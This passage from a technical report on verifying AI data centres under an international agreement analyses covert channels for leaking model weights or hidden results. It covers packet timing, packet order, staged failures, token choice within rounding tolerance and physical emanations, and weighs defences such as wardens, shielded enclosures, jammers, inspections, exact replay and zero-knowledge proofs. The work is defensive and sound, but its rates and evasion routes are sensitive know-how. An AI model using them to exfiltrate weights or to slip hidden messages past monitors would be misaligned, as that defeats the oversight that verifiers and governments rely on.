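A sender can also signal by varying the gaps between packets. *PHY Covert Channels* (Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon, 2014) describes an experiment that varied the gaps by less than a microsecond and sent 81 kbit/s across thousands of miles of a real network carrying other traffic. Software on ordinary computers could not detect the variations. Sending a 1-terabyte model at that rate would take about three years, but the experiment used a single 10 Gb/s link, and the example site needs at least 32 times that capacity.

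Wardens can respond in two ways. Xing and colleagues check the timing of each connection statistically and disturb only those that look suspicious, because delays slow traffic down. In one of their tests, a simple version of the defence cut the sending rate by 25 per cent. This approach relies on good detectors, and Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, found that existing detectors are unreliable when the kind of traffic changes. Cankaya and colleagues use a warden that needs no detector. It holds every packet in a buffer and releases them all on a fixed schedule at the full speed of the link, which removes the original gaps between packets. A delay of about 10 milliseconds would be tolerable for a chat service, where each token already takes at least that long.

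After this treatment the prover can still vary how many packets it puts in each release window. A 100 Gb/s link has room for about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in a 10-millisecond window. The choice of a number between 0 and 625,000 is worth

log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits.

At 100 windows a second, that is about 1.9 kbit/s per link. The example site needs at least four such links to carry its 320 Gb/s, so the total is nearly 8 kbit/s.

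The order of the packets can carry far more. Ten packets addressed to ten different customers can leave in 3.6 million orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits. If all 625,000 packets in a full window were addressed to different customers, their order could in theory carry about 11 million bits per window, or 1.1 Gbit/s. The prover is well placed to exploit this because it controls all the outgoing traffic and owns the router just outside the box, where the order is still intact.

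Cankaya and colleagues propose that the warden allow each connection a fixed number of packets per window and set the order of the connections itself. The prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections. The bandwidth overhead depends on how much filler the warden has to send when a connection has no data ready. With one slot per connection every 10 milliseconds, and a model that produces a token every 10 to 100 milliseconds, up to nine slots in ten would be empty. *NetShaper*, a working system that disguises the size and timing of packets from eavesdroppers, involves the same trade-off and lets the operator choose between stronger protection and lower bandwidth use and delay. Most earlier research on wardens, including NetWarden, considered hidden signals within one connection at a time, so its test results do not show that the ordering defence works.

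A prover could also send hidden messages by staging failures. When a server crashes in the middle of an answer, the verifier sees only that the answer stops, so the prover can encode a message in the stopping point. Cankaya and colleagues take the normal failure rate from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, where 16,384 GPUs suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 96 a day for 200,000 GPUs. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, each stopping point can encode 13 bits, so the channel carries about 1 kbit a day. The example site is half that size and would have half the capacity.

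This estimate counts only the stopping point. The prover could also choose which of several million conversations to interrupt, and when, and each of those choices would add 20 bits or more. The total would still be a few kilobits a day unless the prover staged many more failures than normal, which the verifier could notice in the hashed traffic. If a few kilobits were too much, the warden could cut off some answers at random, so that nobody outside could tell the staged failures from the warden's, but customers would lose those answers.

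Diagnostic reports give the prover another kind of free choice. The tap hashes a GPU's temperature reading like any other payload, but nobody can recompute what the temperature was. If each of 100,000 GPUs sent one reading a second and the prover could alter the last three bits unnoticed, it could send hidden data at 300 kbit/s. No warden can correct this, so the parties would have to agree on rules for the reports, such as one rounded average per pod per hour in a fixed format.

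In the April 2026 research note on network taps, Cankaya estimates that all such measures together could limit covert traffic through the link to about 100 bits a second. Cankaya calls the note's figures informed guesses because data on real edge traffic is lacking. Packet counts alone could carry 19 times as much on a single link, so the estimate can hold only if the defence against hiding messages in packet counts and order also works. The warden must also know every place where a message can be hidden. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, point out that each countermeasure is designed for a particular hiding technique, which makes general defences hard to design.

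A warden that rewrites headers cannot remove messages hidden in the random choices within encrypted connections or in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues rank the answers as by far the largest remaining channel, and the verifier can deal with it only by re-running the work.

### Leaks that bypass the cable

Everything so far assumes that information can leave only through the tapped link. It could also leave through a computer's radio emissions, its noise, changes in the current it draws or the heat it adds to its cooling water, or through a transmitter that a prover who owns the building has hidden there.

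Cankaya's research note surveyed experiments on computers with no network connection and concluded that these physical channels pose "negligible risk", provided that the site has some basic defences. The fastest radio channel it considered carried about 1 kbit/s over 3 metres, at which a single question and answer would take minutes. Only a month later, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) arrived at much higher figures. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.)

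| Path | Possible rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kbit/s at close range, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Experiment with ordinary memory chips |
| Sound in air | 800 kbit/s over 0.7 m, 180 kbit/s over 6 m | Experiments with purpose-built ultrasonic devices |
| Sound in solids | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel | Experiment with purpose-built devices |
| Power cables | 1 kbit/s with software alone, several Mbit/s with a hidden modem | Experiment, and household products on sale |
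| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kbit/s | Calculation |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 Mbit/s across a thin layer of steel and water | Related experiment, not along a pipe |
| Vibrations picked up by optical fibre | Several Mbit/s | Estimate from commercial sensors |

The research note and MIRI disagree for two reasons. The note omits some of the literature, including the radio experiment with memory chips, which dates from 2020. More importantly, it mainly covers what unmodified computers give off, whereas MIRI assumes that a state will hide special hardware inside its servers, where even a trained inspector might not find it. MIRI's assumption is the right one for an agreement between rivals, and under it "negligible" is not a fair description.

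An undiscovered optical fibre would be worse than anything in the table. Fibre is less than a millimetre thick, fits inside almost any solid object and can carry as much data as the official link. A malicious transmitter could also hide messages in the tapped fibres by adding a second colour of light that the tap's sensor doesn't register.

Other physical channels are too slow to matter. Slowly varying magnetic fields can pass through a metal enclosure, but the fastest such signal in the survey reached 100 bits a second through a millimetre of aluminium, and heat is even slower.

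### How far a signal has to be weakened

The verifier cannot list every transmitter that a prover might build, but a law of physics limits them all. The Shannon-Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which any equipment can send information over a noisy channel:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR).

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second and *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power at the receiver. Engineers usually state such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

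MIRI works out what it would take to hold a band 1 GHz wide to 1 kbit/s. Dividing 1,000 by a billion gives

log₂(1 + SNR) = 0.000001, so SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007,

or about −62 dB. The noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. When a signal is this weak, capacity is almost exactly proportional to SNR, so every further 10 dB cuts the leak to a tenth.

The verifier can reach 62 dB by combining an enclosure, which weakens the signal, with a jammer, which transmits random noise to mask what is left. If *P* is the power of the hidden transmitter, *a* the fraction that gets through the enclosure and *J* the power of the jamming noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most *P* × *a* / *J*. An enclosure that weakens signals by 40 dB would leave 22 dB to the jammer, whose noise would then have to be about 160 times as powerful as the hidden transmitter. MIRI cites enclosures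 built to an American intelligence specification that achieve 100 dB on their own over most radio frequencies, but does not count on matching this around a pod because AI racks need so much cooling air, power and cabling.

*P* is the least certain quantity in the formula. It stands for the strongest transmitter that sensors and inspectors would overlook, which no measurement can establish in advance.

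### Enclosures, filters and noise

MIRI sketches a set of defences for a pod of eight racks, each with 72 GPUs. A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds the pod. One millimetre of solid steel stops practically everything at the frequency used in the memory-chip experiment, but signals escape through the openings. Air, water and cables therefore pass through ducts with at least two right-angled bends. The ducts also weaken ultrasound. More metal sheets stand between the racks, and gaps and soft mountings keep vibrations from passing through the floor.

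Inside the enclosure, jammers aim noise at the racks while antennas check for signals that should not be there. The verifier controls the noise, so it can still detect weak signals that the noise would otherwise hide. The jammer can pause briefly, at times the prover cannot predict, while the antennas take readings. Alternatively, the sensor can receive a copy of the noise and subtract it. Commodity radios have suppressed their own noise by 39 dB in this way.

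Power cables are harder to secure because a filter has to let the mains current through. Commercial filters for secret government facilities stop high frequencies but typically pass a band in the kilohertz range. MIRI calculates that a 10 kHz band can carry 10 kbit/s if the signal is as strong as the noise, and 66 kbit/s if it is 100 times stronger. With 64 power cables per pod, the total would be between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s. MIRI expects that adding noise, and using a sensor that subtracts it, could reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable. Even then, the 64 cables might together carry several kilobits a second, which is the survey's limit for all channels combined.

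In this design, the cooling water falls through air inside a transparent tank to interrupt the signal path through the water, and an electrical connection from the tank to the enclosure drains off signals. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if somebody drills up from a tunnel. At the enclosure's boundary, the verifier's equipment converts each light signal into an electrical one and then into new light, so no light from the prover's transmitters gets out. A pod that only serves customers needs a handful of devices for this, while one in a large training run needs hundreds.

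MIRI estimates that the parts cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per pod, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, which manufacturers now make largely by hand. The estimate excludes the cost of guards and inspectors.

Laboratories have measured most of the rates in the table, and companies already sell filters and enclosures of the necessary kind. But the conclusion that a pod can be sealed at this price so that it leaks only a few kilobits a second comes from a three-week desk study, whose author calls it an expectation and invites criticism of the list of channels. Nobody has yet reported building the complete enclosure around a working pod, and MIRI expects that governments would want experts to attack a prototype before relying on such an enclosure.

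Antennas that can pick up a hidden transmitter may also pick up the prover's secrets from honest machines, and researchers have recovered encryption keys from the sounds a processor makes. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the practice of nuclear inspectors, who read their instruments on site under the facility owner's supervision. The prover could also open a random sample of the instruments to look for unauthorised functions. But MIRI wants the exact sensitivity of some sensors to stay secret, so that the prover never knows what would go undetected, and that would be hard if the prover may take the sensors apart.

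### Gates, searches and teardowns

A person can carry more data than any of these channels. Smuggling out one 28-terabyte drive a year is equivalent to running a hidden channel at 7 Mbit/s all year. Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides jointly monitor a data centre's perimeter and the gates that materials pass through, and cite the monitoring rules of the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. They consider this highly feasible within two years, and think that existing fences and cameras may be enough. However, they had the theft of AI chips in mind, and a drive in a pocket will be much harder for guards to spot than a crate of GPUs.

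Inspectors can search inside the building in several ways, and the more thorough ones cost far more. They can switch on a transmitter inside an enclosure and measure how much signal leaks out, which is quick enough to do for most pods. They can open servers and look for parts that should not be there, such as ultrasonic devices, antennas or undeclared drives, but those servers then stand idle. They can also X-ray parts and compare the images with those of a part known to be good. Experts can take equipment away and destroy it in the search. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, which would let the prover run machines on electricity that isn't metered.

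If inspectors take apart racks chosen at random and never overlook a device, their chance of finding hidden hardware follows the same formula as for the challenges to stored hashes. Inspecting ten racks gives a 65 per cent chance if one rack in ten is compromised, but under 10 per cent if one in a hundred is. At MIRI's price of $4 million a rack, ten racks cost $40 million. Even with one rack in ten compromised, a 95 per cent chance would require inspecting 29 racks, which cost $116 million.

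Destructive searches can therefore deter a prover from modifying many of its servers, but they are unlikely to find a single transmitter among the roughly 1,400 such racks of a 100,000-GPU site. Against a lone device, the verifier depends on sensors and on cheaper checks that cover every rack. MIRI's author is unsure whether the inspectors or the people hiding the hardware would have the advantage in a full teardown, and offers only an intuition that a capable agency would change how the prover weighs the risk. That intuition depends on the prover being a covert adversary, who loses if caught even once.

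### What a few kilobits a second can carry

MIRI's low costs depend on accepting a leak of a few kilobits a second. The survey justifies this with the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. That makes 560 billion bits, and at 5 kbit/s they would take about three and a half years to leave the building. Such a rate is also useless for ordinary training spread over several sites, because the machines would have to exchange quantities of data comparable to the model itself at every step. (Some forms of secret work need much less bandwidth.)

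The argument is sound for one channel of 5 kbit/s, but MIRI draws its perimeters around single pods, and a site of 100,000 GPUs has about 174 pods of the size it describes. If every pod leaked 5 kbit/s and all the leaks got out of the building, the total would be 870 kbit/s, enough to leak the same model in about a week. The prover would need a working transmitter in every pod, which would greatly raise the risk of discovery. Still, the parties would have to set the limit for the site as a whole, and the outer walls would need defences too.

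Short messages get through even if the limit holds for the whole site. A token takes about 18 bits, so 5 kbit/s carries nearly 280 tokens a second, or 24 million a day, which is more text than a large staff could read in that time. A prover who secretly uses a declared model to plan a cyberattack or design a weapon needs only the answers, so a leak can matter even when it is a tiny share of the site's total output. Cankaya's research note measures leaks by that share, which for 5 kbit/s is about 0.0003 per cent. Instructions can come in through ordinary prompts, where no limit applies.

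Even the slowest channels can carry the shortest messages. The kilobit a day from staged failures is enough for about 70 tokens or four 256-bit encryption keys. If a hidden computation ran for a month to find one key or answer one yes-or-no question, no realistic limit on leakage would keep the result inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues accept this, and regard secret work that reports its results in very few bits as the main risk their gateway leaves open. The verifier has to find out what the chips were computing to catch such work.

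## Opening a sampled record and re-running the work

When a record matches its stored hash, the verifier knows that those bytes crossed the link at that time, but not what produced them. An undeclared model could have written the text, or the prover could have changed a few words to carry a hidden message. To find out, the verifier has to replay the work, which means running the declared model on the recorded prompt and checking whether it gives the recorded answer.

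Replay needs the sampling rule and its random seed as well as the prompt and the weights. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the sampling rule then picks one token. A common rule adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A program generates the random numbers from the seed, a starting value that lets it produce the same sequence again. Suppose the model scores "sunny" at 3.00 and "cold" at 2.40, and the seed produces random numbers of 0.10 and 0.65. The totals are 3.10 and 3.05, so the rule picks "sunny", and anyone who repeats the step with the same seed should get the same result.

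The prover must not choose the seed, for the same reason that it must not choose the salt for a hash. It could try many values and pick one that makes the output carry a hidden message. Re-running the work with the recorded seed would then reproduce the same output, so the check would pass. The pair of devices that supplies the warden's random numbers could also supply the seeds.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists what else the prover has to log if the verifier is to reproduce the model's calculations down to the last bit. With the prompt and the seed added, the list is as follows:

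| Logged item | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompt, seed and sampling settings | They determine which token the scores lead to |
| Exact weights, in the number format used | A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight gives different scores |
| GPU model | Generations of GPU add and round differently |
| Software versions | An update can change the order of additions |
| How the model is divided among GPUs | The division also affects the order of additions |
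| Batch size at every step | The number of requests processed together affects it too |

Hardware, software and weights rarely change while a site is serving customers. The batch size changes constantly, but logging it takes only one whole number per step. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list that includes the exact template wrapped around the prompt, the state of the caches and the order of requests. It warns that even a complete log does not guarantee a match, because some operations may be random.

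### Why the same model gives different numbers

A calculator that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Computers round in the same way, so the order of additions can change the result.

Almost every number inside a language model is a sum of many products. A GPU splits such a sum among parallel units and then combines their partial results. The software chooses the split to suit the size of the job, which depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is handling together. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason almost all AI services give varying answers.

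In Cankaya's tests, only the number of other requests in a batch mattered, not their content. A verifier could therefore fill the rest of the batch with dummy text and replay one conversation without seeing the others. This may not work for every mixture-of-experts model. In these models, each token passes through only some parts of the network, and other requests can influence which parts it uses.

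Rounding usually changes only the last digits of a score, so it affects which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the example, "sunny" scored 0.05 higher than "cold". If the gap had been 0.0001, adding the numbers in a different order could have put "cold" ahead, and the rest of the answer would have continued from that word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt went through the same model 1,000 times, with no random numbers added, and produced 80 different answers.

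### Checking answers despite the noise

Karvonen and colleagues developed two tests that tolerate these differences. Token-DiFR needs only the text and the seed:

1. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass. This gives the scores for every position at once and is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.
2. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token it would have chosen at each position.
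3. Where the recorded token is a different one, it calculates how far that token fell short.
4. It averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

The shortfall at one position is

*δ* = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *T* *g*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*꜀ + *T* *g*꜀).

Here *ℓ* is a token's score, *g* is its random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that scales the randomness. The subscript v marks the token the verifier chose, and c marks the token the prover claims. If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is zero. If they differ because of an honest near-tie, *δ* is tiny. If the recorded word had been "foggy", with a total of 1.30, *δ* would have been 1.80, far too large for a rounding difference.

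The researchers tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. More than 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

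The test was weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a fault that picked one of the two top tokens at random 1 per cent of the time. It could detect both when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover. An ordinary customer cannot demand this match, but an agreement between states could require it.

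The other test, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's intermediate results, which the prover reduces to a few numbers per token and stores with the record. Two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit compression of the model. But passing the test shows only that the declared model could have processed the text. A prover could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and store valid numbers, so only the test with the seed helps against hidden messages.

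### How much the answers can hide

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the same comparison to limit how much hidden information a compromised server can send. At each position, they work out which tokens the verifier would accept, allowing for the rounding noise an honest server would produce. The server can hide information only in its choice among these tokens, so a set *A* of acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂|*A*| bits, however the message is encoded. This limit is zero bits when only one token is acceptable and one bit when two are.

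Honestly generated tokens occasionally look very unlikely, so Rinberg and colleagues classify a token that fails the test as suspicious if it is among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens, and as dangerous otherwise. A suspicious token can carry at most log₂8 = 3 bits, and the researchers kept such tokens below 0.5 per cent of the total.

Rinberg and colleagues generated answers to 500 real chat prompts with models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, the accepted tokens could carry less than 0.5 per cent of the information that freely chosen tokens could. A free choice from its vocabulary of 151,936 tokens carries about 17 bits, so the limit is about 0.1 bit per token. They describe this as slowing a thief by a factor of 200. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can reduce that factor to about 100.

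A factor of 200 is not enough for a large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues work through the sum for 200,000 GPUs at full load:

200,000 × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bit = 40 Mbit/s.

At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would leak in about 2.3 days, compared with about 20 minutes without any checks. The example site is half as large, so it could leak 20 Mbit/s and lose the model in less than five days. Its leak rate would be thousands of times the few kilobits a second that MIRI wants to allow through a pod's enclosure.

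This sum assumes the worst case, in which the prover controls every answer and uses all of the tolerance. The leak would be smaller if the seeds never left the building, because the receiver would not know them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of positions offer a real choice, typically between two tokens. This suggests a limit nearer 0.02 bit per token for such a receiver, or 8 Mbit/s for 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, the terabyte would still get out in 12 days.

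Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the warden could choose the tokens. For each token, the server would send the warden about 50 candidates with their scores, and the warden would add just enough random noise to mask the rounding differences before picking one. The exchange would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to compute a token. But it would make the warden part of text generation, and nobody has shown how much noise is needed or how it affects the answers.

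### Exact replay

A more thorough remedy is to remove the tolerance. If the verifier can reproduce the calculation bit for bit, only one token is correct at each position, so rounding noise can no longer account for a mismatch.

Cankaya tested whether ordinary serving software allows this by running two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without special settings on rented NVIDIA GPUs. When all the conditions in the table were the same, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. These are called atomic additions, and their order cannot be reproduced from a log. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports another exception, a routine in an NVIDIA library that gave varying results in one test of text generation. The parties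 would therefore have to approve each software version before relying on it.

The verifier may not need the same type of GPU as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, including how they round. For one part of a small 4-billion-parameter model, the program predicted all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the design of most leading systems, but Cankaya expects them to need no new kinds of arithmetic.

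This method is slow, but the verifier checks only a small sample. Replaying 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Three large server processors could do that in a day. If imitating the GPU's order of additions makes the work ten times slower, it would take about 30 processors to finish in the same time.

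Under exact replay, the prover can still influence tokens in one way, by choosing the batch size and then logging it truthfully. This works because different batch sizes can resolve a near-tie between tokens differently. Choosing among 16 sizes gives the prover at most 4 bits of influence per step for the whole batch, and usually less, because few tokens are close to a tie.

Batch-invariant software would remove that freedom, because it always adds in the same order, however many requests share the batch. But it would also remove one sign of hidden work. With ordinary software, a prover who secretly adds eight requests to a batch of 64 may change the rounding in the original 64 answers, and replay can reveal the change. With batch-invariant software those answers stay the same, so the verifier has to detect the extra requests another way. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software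 whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check.

### What is in use now

Batch-invariant software has moved from research into production in about a year. Thinking Machines Lab published its version in September 2025 and obtained 1,000 identical answers from one model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this at first reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent. The team behind SGLang, another serving program, then cut the loss to about 34 per cent.

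*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its large model, describes routines that are batch-invariant from end to end, with minimal overhead. Long conversations run faster when several parts of the GPU share the work, but sharing normally changes the order of additions. DeepSeek therefore wrote a second routine that shares the work but adds in the same order as the first. *Vosti* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang have brought related modes into production, and *Detent* (2026) describes a way to run them at close to normal speed.

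Yet many systems are not deterministic. Rinberg and colleagues sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's public service and found a few differences. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) found published GPU routines whose results depend on the batch. Most of this work also assumes a single type of GPU, although *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtains identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA hardware, but only for one kind of layer.

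Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers to still need statistical tests, because real services mix GPU types and custom software. Cankaya's case for exact replay is stronger under an international agreement, where the parties can require logging and approved software. Statistical tests would still be useful during the transition and for older records without complete logs.

### The auditing environment

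Replay requires the prompt, the answer and the weights in readable form, so it takes place in the sealed auditing environment on the prover's site. This environment handles only the sampled records, and no customer is waiting for the result, so it can be small and slow. In the current design, an audit runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the hashes it has chosen through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser and no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor and no laser. The prover watches the fibre through optical splitters to check that no light travels back.
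2. The prover supplies the matching records and logs, and the environment checks the records against the hashes.
3. A small trusted device passes the inputs of the calculation to a powerful replay machine but holds back the result that the prover claims.
4. The replay machine calculates the result and returns it, and the small device compares it with the claim.
5. Each party has its own small device and its own replay machine in the environment, and the two sets check each other's outputs.
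6. Only a finding in an agreed format, such as "match" or "no match", leaves the environment. It goes out under the same safeguards as the tap's hashes.

Steps 3 and 4 divide the work between a replay machine and a small comparing device because nobody can fully inspect a modern GPU. The comparing device does so little that its owner can build it from simple circuits and check it thoroughly. The replay machine can be an ordinary, untrusted AI server. A sabotaged server could return the claimed result without redoing the work if it received that result, so the comparing device withholds it. In a replay of text generation, for example, the server receives the prompt and the tokens so far, while the comparing device withholds the recorded next token or a hash of the intermediate results.

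Withholding the claim works only if the server cannot obtain it some other way. Prompts are free text, so a prover could hide the false result in a prompt, using a code that its own sabotaged server recognises. The second set of machines is therefore essential, and it should come from a different supplier and share as little software as possible with the first. Cankaya's imitation program, running on an ordinary processor, would be a further check.

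Duplicate machines are of little use if their results can differ even when no one has cheated. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial service that settles disputes by re-running work, likewise says that the parties cannot settle a dispute by simply checking whether two outputs match unless honest runs produce identical bits. Deterministic software is therefore needed for the audit as well as for closing the hidden channel.

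The short finding protects the prover, because the verifier's machines could hide stolen text in a longer report. Even a false "no match" can leak one bit, so the agreed limit on faults has to cover the audit as well as the tap. The parties could also run the audit inside a TEE, but they would then have to trust the chip's maker.

### Proofs instead of replay

A zero-knowledge proof could make most of this equipment unnecessary. This is data that lets the verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here, the statement would be that a model whose weights match an earlier commitment produces this answer from this prompt. The prover would compute the proof on its own machines, so none of the verifier's devices would handle the secret data.

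The main obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer and call the method impractical. That estimate is based on a separate proof for each token, but an auditor who already has the finished answer can check the whole text in one pass.

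At 803 seconds per proof, a GPU completes about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs, a thousandth of the example site, complete about 10,800. If none of those proofs fails, the sampling formula for stored hashes gives 95 per cent confidence that less than 3/10,800, or about 0.028 per cent, of the day's answers were false. If a larger model made each proof take ten times as long, the same GPUs would complete a tenth as many proofs, and the limit would rise to 0.28 per cent.

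Newer systems are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400 billion parameters. On one GPU it proves about 111 tokens a second, in blocks of 1,024. For 100 GPUs working all day, the figures are:

| System | Parameters | GPU time per proof | Proofs a day | False share ruled out | Weights stay hidden |
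|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s | 10,800 | above 0.028% | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 93,000 | above 0.003% | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | about 9 s | 940,000 | above 0.0003% | Yes |

Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the model, and after about 20,000 of them an outsider could reconstruct secret weights. At the rate in the table, that would take about five hours. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the block. It can check every token of an answer, but only against a looser standard, and it does not check random sampling. A prover could therefore still hide messages in the choice of words.

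Comparisons between systems are also rough. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* ran the public version of zkLLM on a slower card and needed 25.5 minutes for a smaller model, nearly twice the published time. It estimates that published systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

Another way to save work is to prove only parts of a calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces. The prover first commits to the values passed between all the pieces, then proves the first piece, the last and three others chosen at random. This took about 21 minutes on a computer without GPUs. A single false piece among the other 161 has a 3 in 161 chance of being chosen, so the verifier would need about 160 audits of the same fault for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The verifier must make the random choice after the prover has committed. Otherwise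 the prover can keep altering the false piece until the choice misses it.

All three newer systems prove a slightly different computation from the one most data centres run, because their proofs require whole-number arithmetic and models normally use rounded fractions. Solberg converts the model to whole numbers, and the converted version picks the same top token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. The converted model is still usable, since its scores on two standard tests remain close to the original's. But if the site serves the original, a proof about the converted model cannot confirm the recorded text. Until operators serve the converted model to their customers, zero-knowledge proofs are less useful against hidden messages than exact replay.

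### Telling an error from a violation

Serious faults happen without bad intent. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. To a verifier, those answers would have looked like systematic tampering.

Statistical tests will produce false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues give two figures for how often their test wrongly flags an honest token, 1 in 100 in one passage and 1 in 10,000 in another. Even at the lower rate, an honest 600-token answer has a 6 per cent chance of containing a flagged token, so an audit of 3,200 such answers would flag about 190 of them. A single flag is therefore only a reason to look further.

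Exact replay makes each mismatch much more informative. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and software, so they act as a signature. Suppose an answer fails replay with the logged batch size of 64. The auditing environment can try other sizes, earlier software versions and other GPU types. If a batch size of 72 reproduces every bit, the parties know the actual batch size but not why the log was wrong. It may be a clerical error, or the prover may have hidden eight requests.

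To settle that, the parties would follow their agreed procedure for disclosing progressively more information. They might first repeat the replay on another machine, in case the audit was at fault, and then try alternative settings. Next they would open more records from the same GPU, the same customer and the same hour. These could help distinguish a faulty chip, which should damage answers regardless of who receives them, from hidden messages, which have to reach particular recipients. Finally, inspectors could remove the GPU and test it.

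The frequency of mismatches is also evidence. Suppose trials before the agreement show that honest faults spoil one record in 10,000. Among 3,200 sampled records, the verifier should expect about a third of a mismatch on average. If the faults are independent, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 50,000. But one bug can spoil thousands of records at once, so the verifier should investigate a cluster of mismatches before accusing anyone.

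Any mismatch rate the parties tolerate also gives the prover room to cheat. The example site sends up to 200 million tokens a second. If the prover may falsify one answer in 10,000 and blame faults, 20,000 tokens a second can carry 17 bits each, or 340 kbit/s. A 1-terabyte model would take about nine months to leak at that rate. The parties therefore have a strong reason to measure how often working GPUs silently make mistakes, and to investigate mismatches even when they are within the tolerated rate.

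### How far training can be replayed

Training is harder to replay. After each batch of examples, the system works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then combines these changes across many GPUs. Standard software for the backward step often uses atomic additions. *FoldAttention* tested three common routines for part of this step, running each routine three times on the same input. The three runs gave identical bits in 1 of 73 cases for the first routine, 3 of 141 for the second and 11 of 136 for the third. Two of the routines also have a deterministic mode, which gave identical bits every time.

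DeepSeek reports that its whole training system is now deterministic. GPU units used to add their results to one shared total in the order they arrived. Now each unit has its own storage area, and the system adds up the areas in a fixed order. DeepSeek did this to find bugs and understand sudden failures in training, so developers have their own reasons to adopt deterministic training.

Checking a training run by sampling takes a lot of compute, even when the training is deterministic. Suppose a run occupies all 100,000 GPUs for 60 days and the prover saves the model's state every hour. The verifier can start from one saved state, repeat an hour of training and compare the result with the next saved state. This takes about 100 hours on 1,000 GPUs. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover who falsified 1 per cent of the 1,440 hours, the verifier would have to repeat more than 250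 hours of training, or about a sixth of the run. Shorter segments would reduce the compute needed for each check, but the prover would have to store many more copies of the state.

Proofs of training exist only at a small scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds, depending on model size, for a challenge of 512 tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens.

The tap at the network edge would also capture little of the evidence that such checks need. During training, the intermediate results and saved states move between machines inside the building, so the tap would record the training data coming in and perhaps the finished model going out, but none of the steps in between.

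## Work that stays inside the cluster

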